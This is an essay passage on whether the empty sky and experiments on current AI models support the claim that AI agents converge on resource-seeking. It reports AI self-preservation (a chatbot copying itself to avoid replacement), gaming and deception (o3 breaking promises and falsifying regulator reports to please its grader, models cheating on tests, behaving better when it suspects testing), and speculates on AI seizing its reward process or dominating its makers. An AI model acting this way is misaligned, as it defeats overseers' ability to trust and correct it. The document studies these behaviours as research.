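Machines might also expand without using much energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* gives the example of a ten-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the sunlight that falls on one square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours. A civilization could send one probe to each of the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light-years by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each probe then built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years, and no infrared survey would detect them.

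In the paper, Sergey Ivliev still treats the silence as informative. Probes this cheap to build should have reached the Solar System if even one old civilization nearby had made them, and nobody has found any. He concludes that civilizations able to build such machines probably never arose in our part of the galaxy. The argument would be stronger if someone had searched the Solar System thoroughly, but a dormant ten-kilogram object in the asteroid belt would be much too small for existing surveys to find.

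Quiet expansion would support only part of the convergence claim. It would suggest that many agents find a presence around other stars useful, perhaps as insurance against disaster. But an agent that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would have little reason to leave most of a star's light unused. If the galaxy were full of small, idle probes, the agents that sent them would be much less acquisitive than Bostrom's sand-counting machine.

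### Calculating what silence is worth

Olson and Ord define q as the share of civilizations at humanity's stage that go on to expand across space. They treat q as unknown, and it reflects every reason a civilization might fail to expand, including extinction and a decision to give up technology. A low q could therefore mean that civilizations are content, that their machines live quietly, as Rees and Livio imagine, or that most civilizations destroy themselves first.

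Let N be the average number of civilizations that we would have noticed by now if they had expanded. We leave out any that are too distant, too recent or too quiet. If civilizations arise independently and at random, the chance of seeing no expander is

P(silence) = exp(−Nq)

where exp(−Nq) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −Nq. The 95 percent rule for failed searches comes from the same formula, since exp(−3) is about 0.05.

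The strong version of the convergence claim predicts that civilizations able to expand usually will. Suppose, using invented numbers, that q is 0.5 if this claim is true of civilizations and 0.01 if it is false. The first number is well below 1 because some civilizations would die out before they could leave home.

If N is 10, the chance of silence is exp(−5), or 0.7 percent, if the convergence claim is true, and exp(−0.1), or 90 percent, if it is false. Silence then gives a likelihood ratio of about 134 to 1 against the claim. If N is 0.01, silence is almost certain either way, and the ratio is only 1.005 to 1.

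We don't know which value of N is closer to the truth, so suppose the two are equally likely. The chance of silence, averaged over both, is 50.1 percent if the claim is true and 95.2 percent if it is false. Silence is therefore 1.9 times as likely if the claim is false, and someone who gave the claim a 50 percent chance should lower it to about 34 percent.

That is a conclusion about civilizations, and transporting it to AI weakens it further. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the convergence claim for civilizations and the one for artificial agents are true or false together, and that otherwise they are independent. Belief in the claim for artificial agents then falls from 50 percent to

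0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 45%

With this 30 percent link, no astronomical evidence could push that belief below 35 percent.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. Belief in both claims starts at 50 percent in every row.

| Inputs | Silence counts against convergence in civilizations by | Belief about civilizations | Belief about artificial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.9 to 1 | 34% | 45% |
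| N is certainly 10 | 134 to 1 | 1% | 35% |
| 90 percent chance that N is 10 | 8.7 to 1 | 10% | 38% |
| 10 percent chance that N is 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 48% | 49% |
| Higher value of N is 1,000 instead of 10 | 1.005 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| q is 0.9 instead of 0.5 if the claim is true | 1.9 to 1 | 34% | 45% |
| q is 0.2 instead of 0.01 if the claim is false | 1.1 to 1 | 47% | 49% |
| We would notice only one expander in ten | 1.2 to 1 | 45% | 48% |
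| 90 percent chance that the two claims are linked | 1.9 to 1 | 34% | 36% |

The number of civilizations affects the chance of an empty sky far more than q, the share of them that expand. With ten civilizations, a q of 0.5 already makes an empty sky very unlikely, so raising q to 0.9 makes almost no difference.

Silence is weaker evidence about convergence when the higher value of N is 1,000. With that many civilizations, even a 1 percent share would give ten visible expanders on average, so we should expect to see some whether or not the claim is true. If we see none, we should conclude that N is 0.01, which means there were too few civilizations to learn anything from. Silence is informative about convergence only if N is in a middle range, where we would see many expanders if the claim is true and few if it is false.

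Someone who firmly believes in convergence can easily reconcile that belief with the empty sky. With the original inputs, they would go from 50 to 99 percent confidence that N is 0.01 and conclude that we see nobody because almost nobody was there.

An empty sky also counts less against convergence if a larger share of civilizations would expand even if convergence is false. If inherited drives alone would lead one civilization in five to expand to other stars, silence is surprising whether or not convergence is true, so it is weak evidence about instrumental reasoning.

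### Does missing alien AI make AI safer?

The 2011 essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* cites the empty sky as evidence against the idea that AI with inhuman goals is the greatest danger to humanity, since a machine that turned everything within reach into paperclips ought to be visible. It calls the Fermi paradox the only data available for criticizing that idea, short of working directly on advanced AI. That may have been reasonable in 2011, but researchers can now run experiments on capable AI systems.

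Carl Shulman, discussing such arguments online, showed how little silence does if intelligence is probably rare. Shulman's example starts with four possibilities, and looking at the sky eliminates only the first:

| Possibility | Before looking | After seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is common and visible | 20% | 0% |
| Intelligence is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% |
| Intelligence is common but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% |
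| Intelligence is rare | 70% | 87.5% |

The relative probabilities of the three remaining possibilities don't change, because the silence was equally likely under each. Most of the probability goes to the view that intelligence is rare. If that is right, the absence of machines is not reassuring, because the first civilization to build AI could still lose control of it.

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues more carefully that the more confident we are that civilizations like ours are common and that something usually stops them, the less likely it is that an expanding AI is what stops them. Conversely, confidence that AI is the main danger should make us think that such civilizations are rare. But the essay also mentions a way that AI could be extremely dangerous without conflicting with the silence. A planet might have almost no chance of producing intelligent life, and any that did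 appear might have only a one in ten chance of getting through the development of AI safely.

### Counting observers

Katja Grace's *SIA says AI is no big threat* tries to get around the possibility that civilizations are rare by using the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favors hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they imply. If one hypothesis implies a single civilization like ours and another implies a million, SIA multiplies the odds of the second over the first by a million.

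If AI is about to escape human control on Earth and transform much of the reachable universe, no other civilization in our region can have reached that point before us, or it would already have transformed our surroundings. Nearly all of the Great Filter must then lie behind us, and civilizations at our stage must be extremely rare. SIA favors hypotheses on which there are many such civilizations, so it counts heavily against this future. In Shulman's example, applying SIA would eliminate the 87.5 percent probability of rare intelligence and leave the other two possibilities at 50 percent each.

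In Olson and Ord's model, how strongly an empty sky favors a low q depends heavily on whether we accept SIA, a philosophical principle. Suppose N could be anything from one ten-billionth to ten billion, with every power of ten equally likely. The probability of the silence alone favors a q of 0.01 over a q of 0.5 by about 1.2 to 1. Olson and Ord show that, with a range this wide, accepting SIA means dividing the prior probability of each q by q, which raises the ratio to 50 to 1.

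That principle is disputed. A common objection is that it would make us almost certain, without any experiment, that the universe contains enormous numbers of observers. Grace also considers a rival, the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers. Its answer depends on which class we use, and nobody knows how to choose one. If the class includes AI systems, we should not expect AI to take over the universe, because if it did, we would probably have been one of its countless AI systems. If the class excludes them, we should expect AI to take over.

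Olson and Ord suggest a way to test the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favors slow expansion because slow expanders leave more room for observers like us. Under SIA, someone who initially thought that top speeds of one-tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light were equally likely would have to favor the slower one by 729 to 1. Building a ship much faster than that would be evidence against using SIA this way. A search that found no expanders would also weaken the prediction, because slow expanders would be easier to see than fast ones.

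Shulman raised another difficulty. A future with advanced AI could contain vast numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours, so under SIA we would be confident that we are simulations ourselves. In that case, we could learn little from our empty sky about civilizations outside the simulation.

Even someone who accepts SIA has little reason to relax. In *Beware Future Filters*, Robin Hanson writes that Grace's thesis found all three main ways of assigning such probabilities make future filters larger than we would otherwise think. He drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity and became much keener on building refuges. If a galaxy-conquering AI is less likely, then something else is more likely to stop civilizations, possibly an AI that never spreads through space. A low q also doesn't show that machines lack ambition, since most civilizations might die before they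 build any.

### Does AI keep civilizations at home?

The 2026 essay on AI systems that rule their makers draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same lack of visible aliens. Its author thinks we are unlikely to be the first civilization, so something must prevent most of the others from growing large enough to see. Biological species left to themselves are unlikely to all show restraint for millions of years, but a single AI in charge could enforce it by persuasion, extermination or force. The essay also argues that researchers should be skeptical of plans for AI that helps people without dominating them, because if such plans usually worked, we would expect to see other civilizations.

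Ivliev discusses Sergey Popov's milder suggestion that AI advisers might talk civilizations out of expanding if their main motives for doing so were prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that a rational adviser could also recommend expansion, to gather knowledge or to avoid keeping everything on one vulnerable planet.

The essay's argument has a gap at the start. Its author accepts that we may be early but finds it much harder to believe that we are first. But we need only be first among the civilizations we could have seen, which is quite possible if N is small. The silence itself makes a small N more likely, raising the chance that N is 0.01 from 50 to 69 percent in the original calculation.

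Domination would not explain the silence by itself either. One of the essay's readers pointed out that we see no large AI civilizations, so the ruling machines would also have to want to stay small. If the convergence claim is true, most of them would have a reason to expand, and their power over their makers would make expansion easier. The essay's explanation works only if the machines are strong enough to control a whole civilization and nearly always choose restraint.

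To explain an empty sky, ruling AIs would have to prefer not to expand, with very few exceptions. Suppose one in a hundred prefers to expand. With ten civilizations in view, the chance of seeing no expander is still about 90 percent. With a thousand, it is about 1 in 22,000. The more civilizations we assume in order to rule out being first, the more alike their machines would have to be, even though different species would have built them for different purposes.

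## What tests on existing AI systems show

Existing AI systems are an alternative to alien civilizations as evidence about what artificial agents will want. Researchers can observe these systems, and they come from the kind of training that people worry about, so researchers don't have to correct for an evolutionary past. They can also copy a system, change one thing about the copy and run both versions on the same task.

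Test results are often hard to interpret, though. Suppose an agent takes extra computing time during a task, or acts to avoid being switched off. It may have a lasting preference for such things, similar to an inherited drive. It may be pursuing an instrumental subgoal, because computing time or staying on would help with its task. Or it may be acting out a role learned from human text. Only an instrumental subgoal would directly support the convergence claim.

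### The chatbot that copied itself

In July 2025 Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that copied itself onto another server after learning it would be replaced. He concluded that it really did not want to be shut down. An essay in Quanta Magazine compared this story with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. In Apollo's test, the researchers had told a chatbot that its goal was to advance renewable energy, that nothing else mattered and that it must succeed at all costs. They also gave it a company email saying that its replacement would not pursue that goal. Hinton told the magazine that he had based his remarks on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so the transcripts may not describe the case he had in mind.

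The essay attributes the chatbot's behavior entirely to its instructions, because people told it to care. But they told it to care about renewable energy, not about surviving. The instructions are a good reason to doubt that the chatbot had a survival instinct, but not that it had an instrumental subgoal, since Hinton and Omohundro predict that an agent will avoid replacement in order to keep working on its assigned goal.

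Boudry thinks apparent deception and blackmail by language models are largely role-play, which comes from their ability to continue a story. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who points out that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would, just as it will declare undying love in a romance novel. Boudry thinks a real desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He adds in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that the convergence argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

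The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further in Quanta Magazine, arguing that a system can care about its survival only if its own activity keeps it in existence, as a cell's does. Nothing a language model writes keeps the model in existence, so in his view self-preservation cannot begin as a subgoal. He may be right about caring, but Russell's coffee robot cares about nothing and still disables the person who might switch it off. Di Paolo's argument therefore leaves open how an AI agent would behave.

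### Separating a drive, a subgoal and a role

The renewable-energy test combined a dramatic story with a task that the chatbot could complete only by surviving. An experimenter could vary these two features separately. A version without the drama might be a routine office task with no villains and no mention of replacement, with a shutdown scheduled either before or after the work is due. The table gives invented rates at which an agent might avoid shutdown under each explanation.

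| Explanation | Dramatic story, survival helps | Dramatic story, survival doesn't help | Plain setting, survival helps | Plain setting, survival doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing drive | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Instrumental subgoal | 60% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Role-play | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |

The test that Quanta describes belongs in the first column, where all three explanations predict the same result. Tests in the other three columns would distinguish the explanations, and a mixture of causes would give rates between those that the explanations predict.

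Even with this design, role-play could look like instrumental reasoning, because a model playing a clever schemer should also stop scheming when there is nothing to gain. Researchers could instead test choices that no story is about. They could also run the same test on versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions were trained on the same human text, so if the behavior appears only in the later one, the text alone can't explain it. Mitchell recommends studying open models, whose training data researchers can inspect. Researchers could also remove stories about rogue machines from that data and retrain the model.

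Models may also recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that this recognition has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. A model that resists shutdown less often when a scenario looks like a test might be behaving well only because it expects someone to check.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

The best available experiment uses several of these remedies, though it measures whether models seek approval, not whether they seek survival or resources. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to do what they intend behaves the same as one that aims for the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these aims by changing what models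 believed about the grader.

The researchers began with choices that hardly matter, such as whether a program puts text in single or double quotation marks. For each experiment, they made two copies of a model and trained one on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed. None of the documents described how AI systems behave, so the models had no behavior to imitate. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers compared how often each used double quotation marks.

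The documents had to give the parties opposing preferences because models that saw only one party's preference tended to assume that everyone else shared it. If the documents had said only that the grader liked double quotation marks, a model that used them might have been trying to please users rather than the grader.

Højmark and colleagues measured the difference between the copies in log-odds:

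gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader prefers them and the other party does not, and R₂ is the share when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the other party. Log-odds are useful because a habit that is already very common or very rare can't change by many percentage points.

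The researchers checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other kinds of task, it still worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership. The version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on those tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

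They then applied the method to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four stages of a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. At each stage they used 36 copies of the model, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of parties and two directions per pair. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, though it should have grown there too if later versions had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase in following the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

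### Broken promises

Højmark and colleagues also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could complete its programming task only with that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

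| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 to 1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 to 1 |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the documents about a grader who rewarded finishing changed its behavior little. The documents about a grader who rewarded honesty had a large effect, making a mostly dishonest model keep its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

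In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late version restated the leadership's view that any broken commitment was a failure. It then wrote that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and decided to make the promise and break it.

Another check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Their training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to cheat. On one coding habit, the version based on gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The version based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. So cheating went with greater interest in the grader in both cases, but the increase was much larger in the gpt-oss-120b version.

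The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the test may have been poorly set up. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many adjustments to get reliable results, warn that a poor setup could explain a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model. The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, and this failed replication is a good reason not to generalize from it yet.

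### What kind of motive is reward-seeking?

Role-play is a poor explanation of the o3 results. Hardly any of the many stories about machines deceiving their makers involve a betrayal over details such as quotation marks. The tendency also grew during reinforcement learning, even though every version started from the same human text. Training could have taught the model to play an AI system that is anxious about its score, but then the training would have selected that role.

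The o3 result is also the best reply to Boudry, who says a real drive can come only from direct programming or from blind selection over thousands of generations. OpenAI's engineers presumably did not program o3 to put the grader's wishes above their own, and no population of o3 models competed to reproduce. Ordinary training on tasks seems to have been enough to produce a fairly general motive that nobody asked for. But that motive was for approval, which is very different from dominance, and Boudry could fairly say that a model seeking its grader's approval is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one.

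It is harder to tell whether reward-seeking is a drive or a subgoal. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other objective, for instance to avoid being modified, but their test does not show which kind a model is. A further experiment might show this if the documents also taught the model that nobody would ever read or use the scores from a certain kind of task. On those tasks, the model should keep trying to please the grader if it has a drive for approval, and stop if it seeks approval as a means to something else.

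The broken promises hint that the model had a drive to please graders, since it was taking a test and gained nothing by pleasing one. But in some transcripts the model guessed that it was still in training, so it may have broken its promises because it expected to gain something by pleasing a grader.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which pushing the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its score in training. Nobody can run this experiment on an alien civilization, or even on a person. The result is good evidence that the representation influences what the model does, though it doesn't show why the model wants approval.

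### A habit that outlasts its usefulness

A much smaller experiment followed a habit from being helpful to being harmful. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D. The training rewarded correct answers, whether or not the model had followed the hint. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment.

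After 100 updates, the researchers tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. The models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost all the wrong hints.

Soubki and colleagues track such changes with the Price equation. They treat a model's possible answers like a population of animals, and the change in each answer's probability like an animal's number of offspring. Suppose 40 percent of answers copy the hint, and one update makes those answers 1.06 times as likely and the rest 0.96 times as likely. The share that copies rises to 0.4 × 1.06 = 42.4 percent. If every update favored copying by the same ratio, that share would exceed 99.9 percent after 100 updates.

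The equation can't predict which habits will spread, any more than it can in biology. It does show one way that reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more closely than other gradient-based training does. The model learns from the answers it produces, so those answers must vary for training to work. In the researchers' simplified simulation, a habit that appeared in none of the possible answers could not spread, however much reward it would have earned. If a model never tries to get extra computing time, for example, reward can't directly reinforce that behavior.

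Following bad hints only partly resembles an inherited drive, such as the one that leads young turtles toward hotel lights. The model had no way of knowing that every hint was now wrong, so it may have been using the best method it knew. The case for a drive would be much stronger if the model kept following hints after being told they were wrong. The experiment still shows that training can spread a habit nobody chose to reward, here within 100 updates and without competition between models.

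### Why varied training may favor general motives

Companies now train models on many kinds of tasks, and this variety may affect which motives survive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that task variety could be one such pressure. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

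An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed at each task either by using a trick that works only on that task or by predicting what the grader will reward. At first, it uses the trick a thousand times as often. Each round of training on a task multiplies the strength of both that task's trick and grader prediction by 1.1, and there are 100 rounds across all tasks. Each trick grows stronger only during its own task's rounds, while grader prediction grows stronger in all 100.

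| Number of tasks | Rounds for each task | Growth of each trick | Growth of the general habit | Final share of the general habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13,781 times | 13,781 times | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 117 times | 13,781 times | 11% |
| 4 | 25 | 10.8 times | 13,781 times | 56% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.6 times | 13,781 times | 84% |

The arithmetic would be the same for any other habit that helped on every task. Gathering computing time could spread this way if it helped that widely, but so could reading the instructions carefully. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that lead a model to score as well as possible in training. The paper also says it is far from certain that any of these motives will arise, partly because developers have techniques that help models with well-behaved motives score nearly as well.

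Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader is a reliable way to get a high score under almost any scoring rule. This is close to the convergence claim, with scoring rules in place of final goals, but the mechanism can be quite different. Bostrom's agents recognize that resources would serve their goals, whereas training can strengthen a useful behavior without the model ever reasoning about why it is useful. If this is common, AI systems could converge on the same behavior even if instrumental reasoning had little influence on them.

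The evidence so far concerns graders and hints. None of these experiments measured whether a model gathered more resources than its task needed, so they are only indirect evidence about what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model that wanted reward badly enough might try to take control of the process that produces it. This prediction comes from theory, like the predictions about aliens, but researchers can test it.

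### AI systems and aliens as samples

Existing AI systems are the better sample in two respects, and a civilization able to expand would be better in two others, but no one has observed such a civilization.

| | Existing AI systems | Alien civilizations able to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Many, but closely related | None observed |
| Likeness of origin | Trained by the same general method as the systems people worry about | Evolved, or built by makers who evolved |
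| Level of capability | Cannot yet settle another star system | Could settle other star systems |
| Room to act | Usually a supervised task with a few options | Possibly an empty galaxy |

The number of cases is smaller than it looks. Højmark and colleagues made 144 copies of o3, but all of them came from one training run. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that n related cases are worth, if the results of any two have a correlation of ρ:

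n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 144 copies provide about as much information as two independent observations, and no number of further copies would raise that above two. The copies are enough to measure o3 precisely, but they provide much less evidence about what reinforcement learning does in general. Researchers need more training runs by different developers to learn that, and they can get them, whereas they can't arrange to see more civilizations.

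Similar origins help considerably, because researchers don't have to guess how a motive produced by natural selection would carry over to a trained network. They still have to generalize from one kind of trained system to another. The o3 versions, for example, had no safety training, which a company would normally add before releasing a model. But an experimenter can add safety training to the same model and repeat the test. Researchers couldn't do the same with aliens, because they would have to remove a civilization's evolutionary past to see whether it still wanted to expand.

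On capability, alien civilizations have the advantage over existing AI systems as evidence. Most of the o3 tests were short programming tasks, very different from running a company or a research program for months. Apollo Research writes in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it now prioritizes studying how trends in training shape behavior, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. The four stages of o3 are a small example of such a trend. Extending the trend to systems far more capable than people is risky, since a system might behave one way until it was able to succeed at something else. Højmark and colleagues also worry that more capable models may notice that their beliefs were implanted, which would stop the method from working.

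Room to act is the hardest of the four to improve. An experiment in which a model can only keep or break a promise can't show what the model would do with a fleet of probes. Restraint in a small test is also hard to interpret, because an agent surrounded by people has good reasons to behave well that don't depend on its final goals. Tarsney's analysis suggests that convergence should be strongest where an agent has a good chance of nearly unlimited power, and no experiment comes close to offering that. Experimenters can gradually raise the stakes with larger budgets, longer tasks and looser supervision, and see whether the behavior changes. But they can't safely test an AI system by giving it real freedom. A civilization with starships would already have had that freedom, and astronomers could study what it did without taking the risk of granting it.
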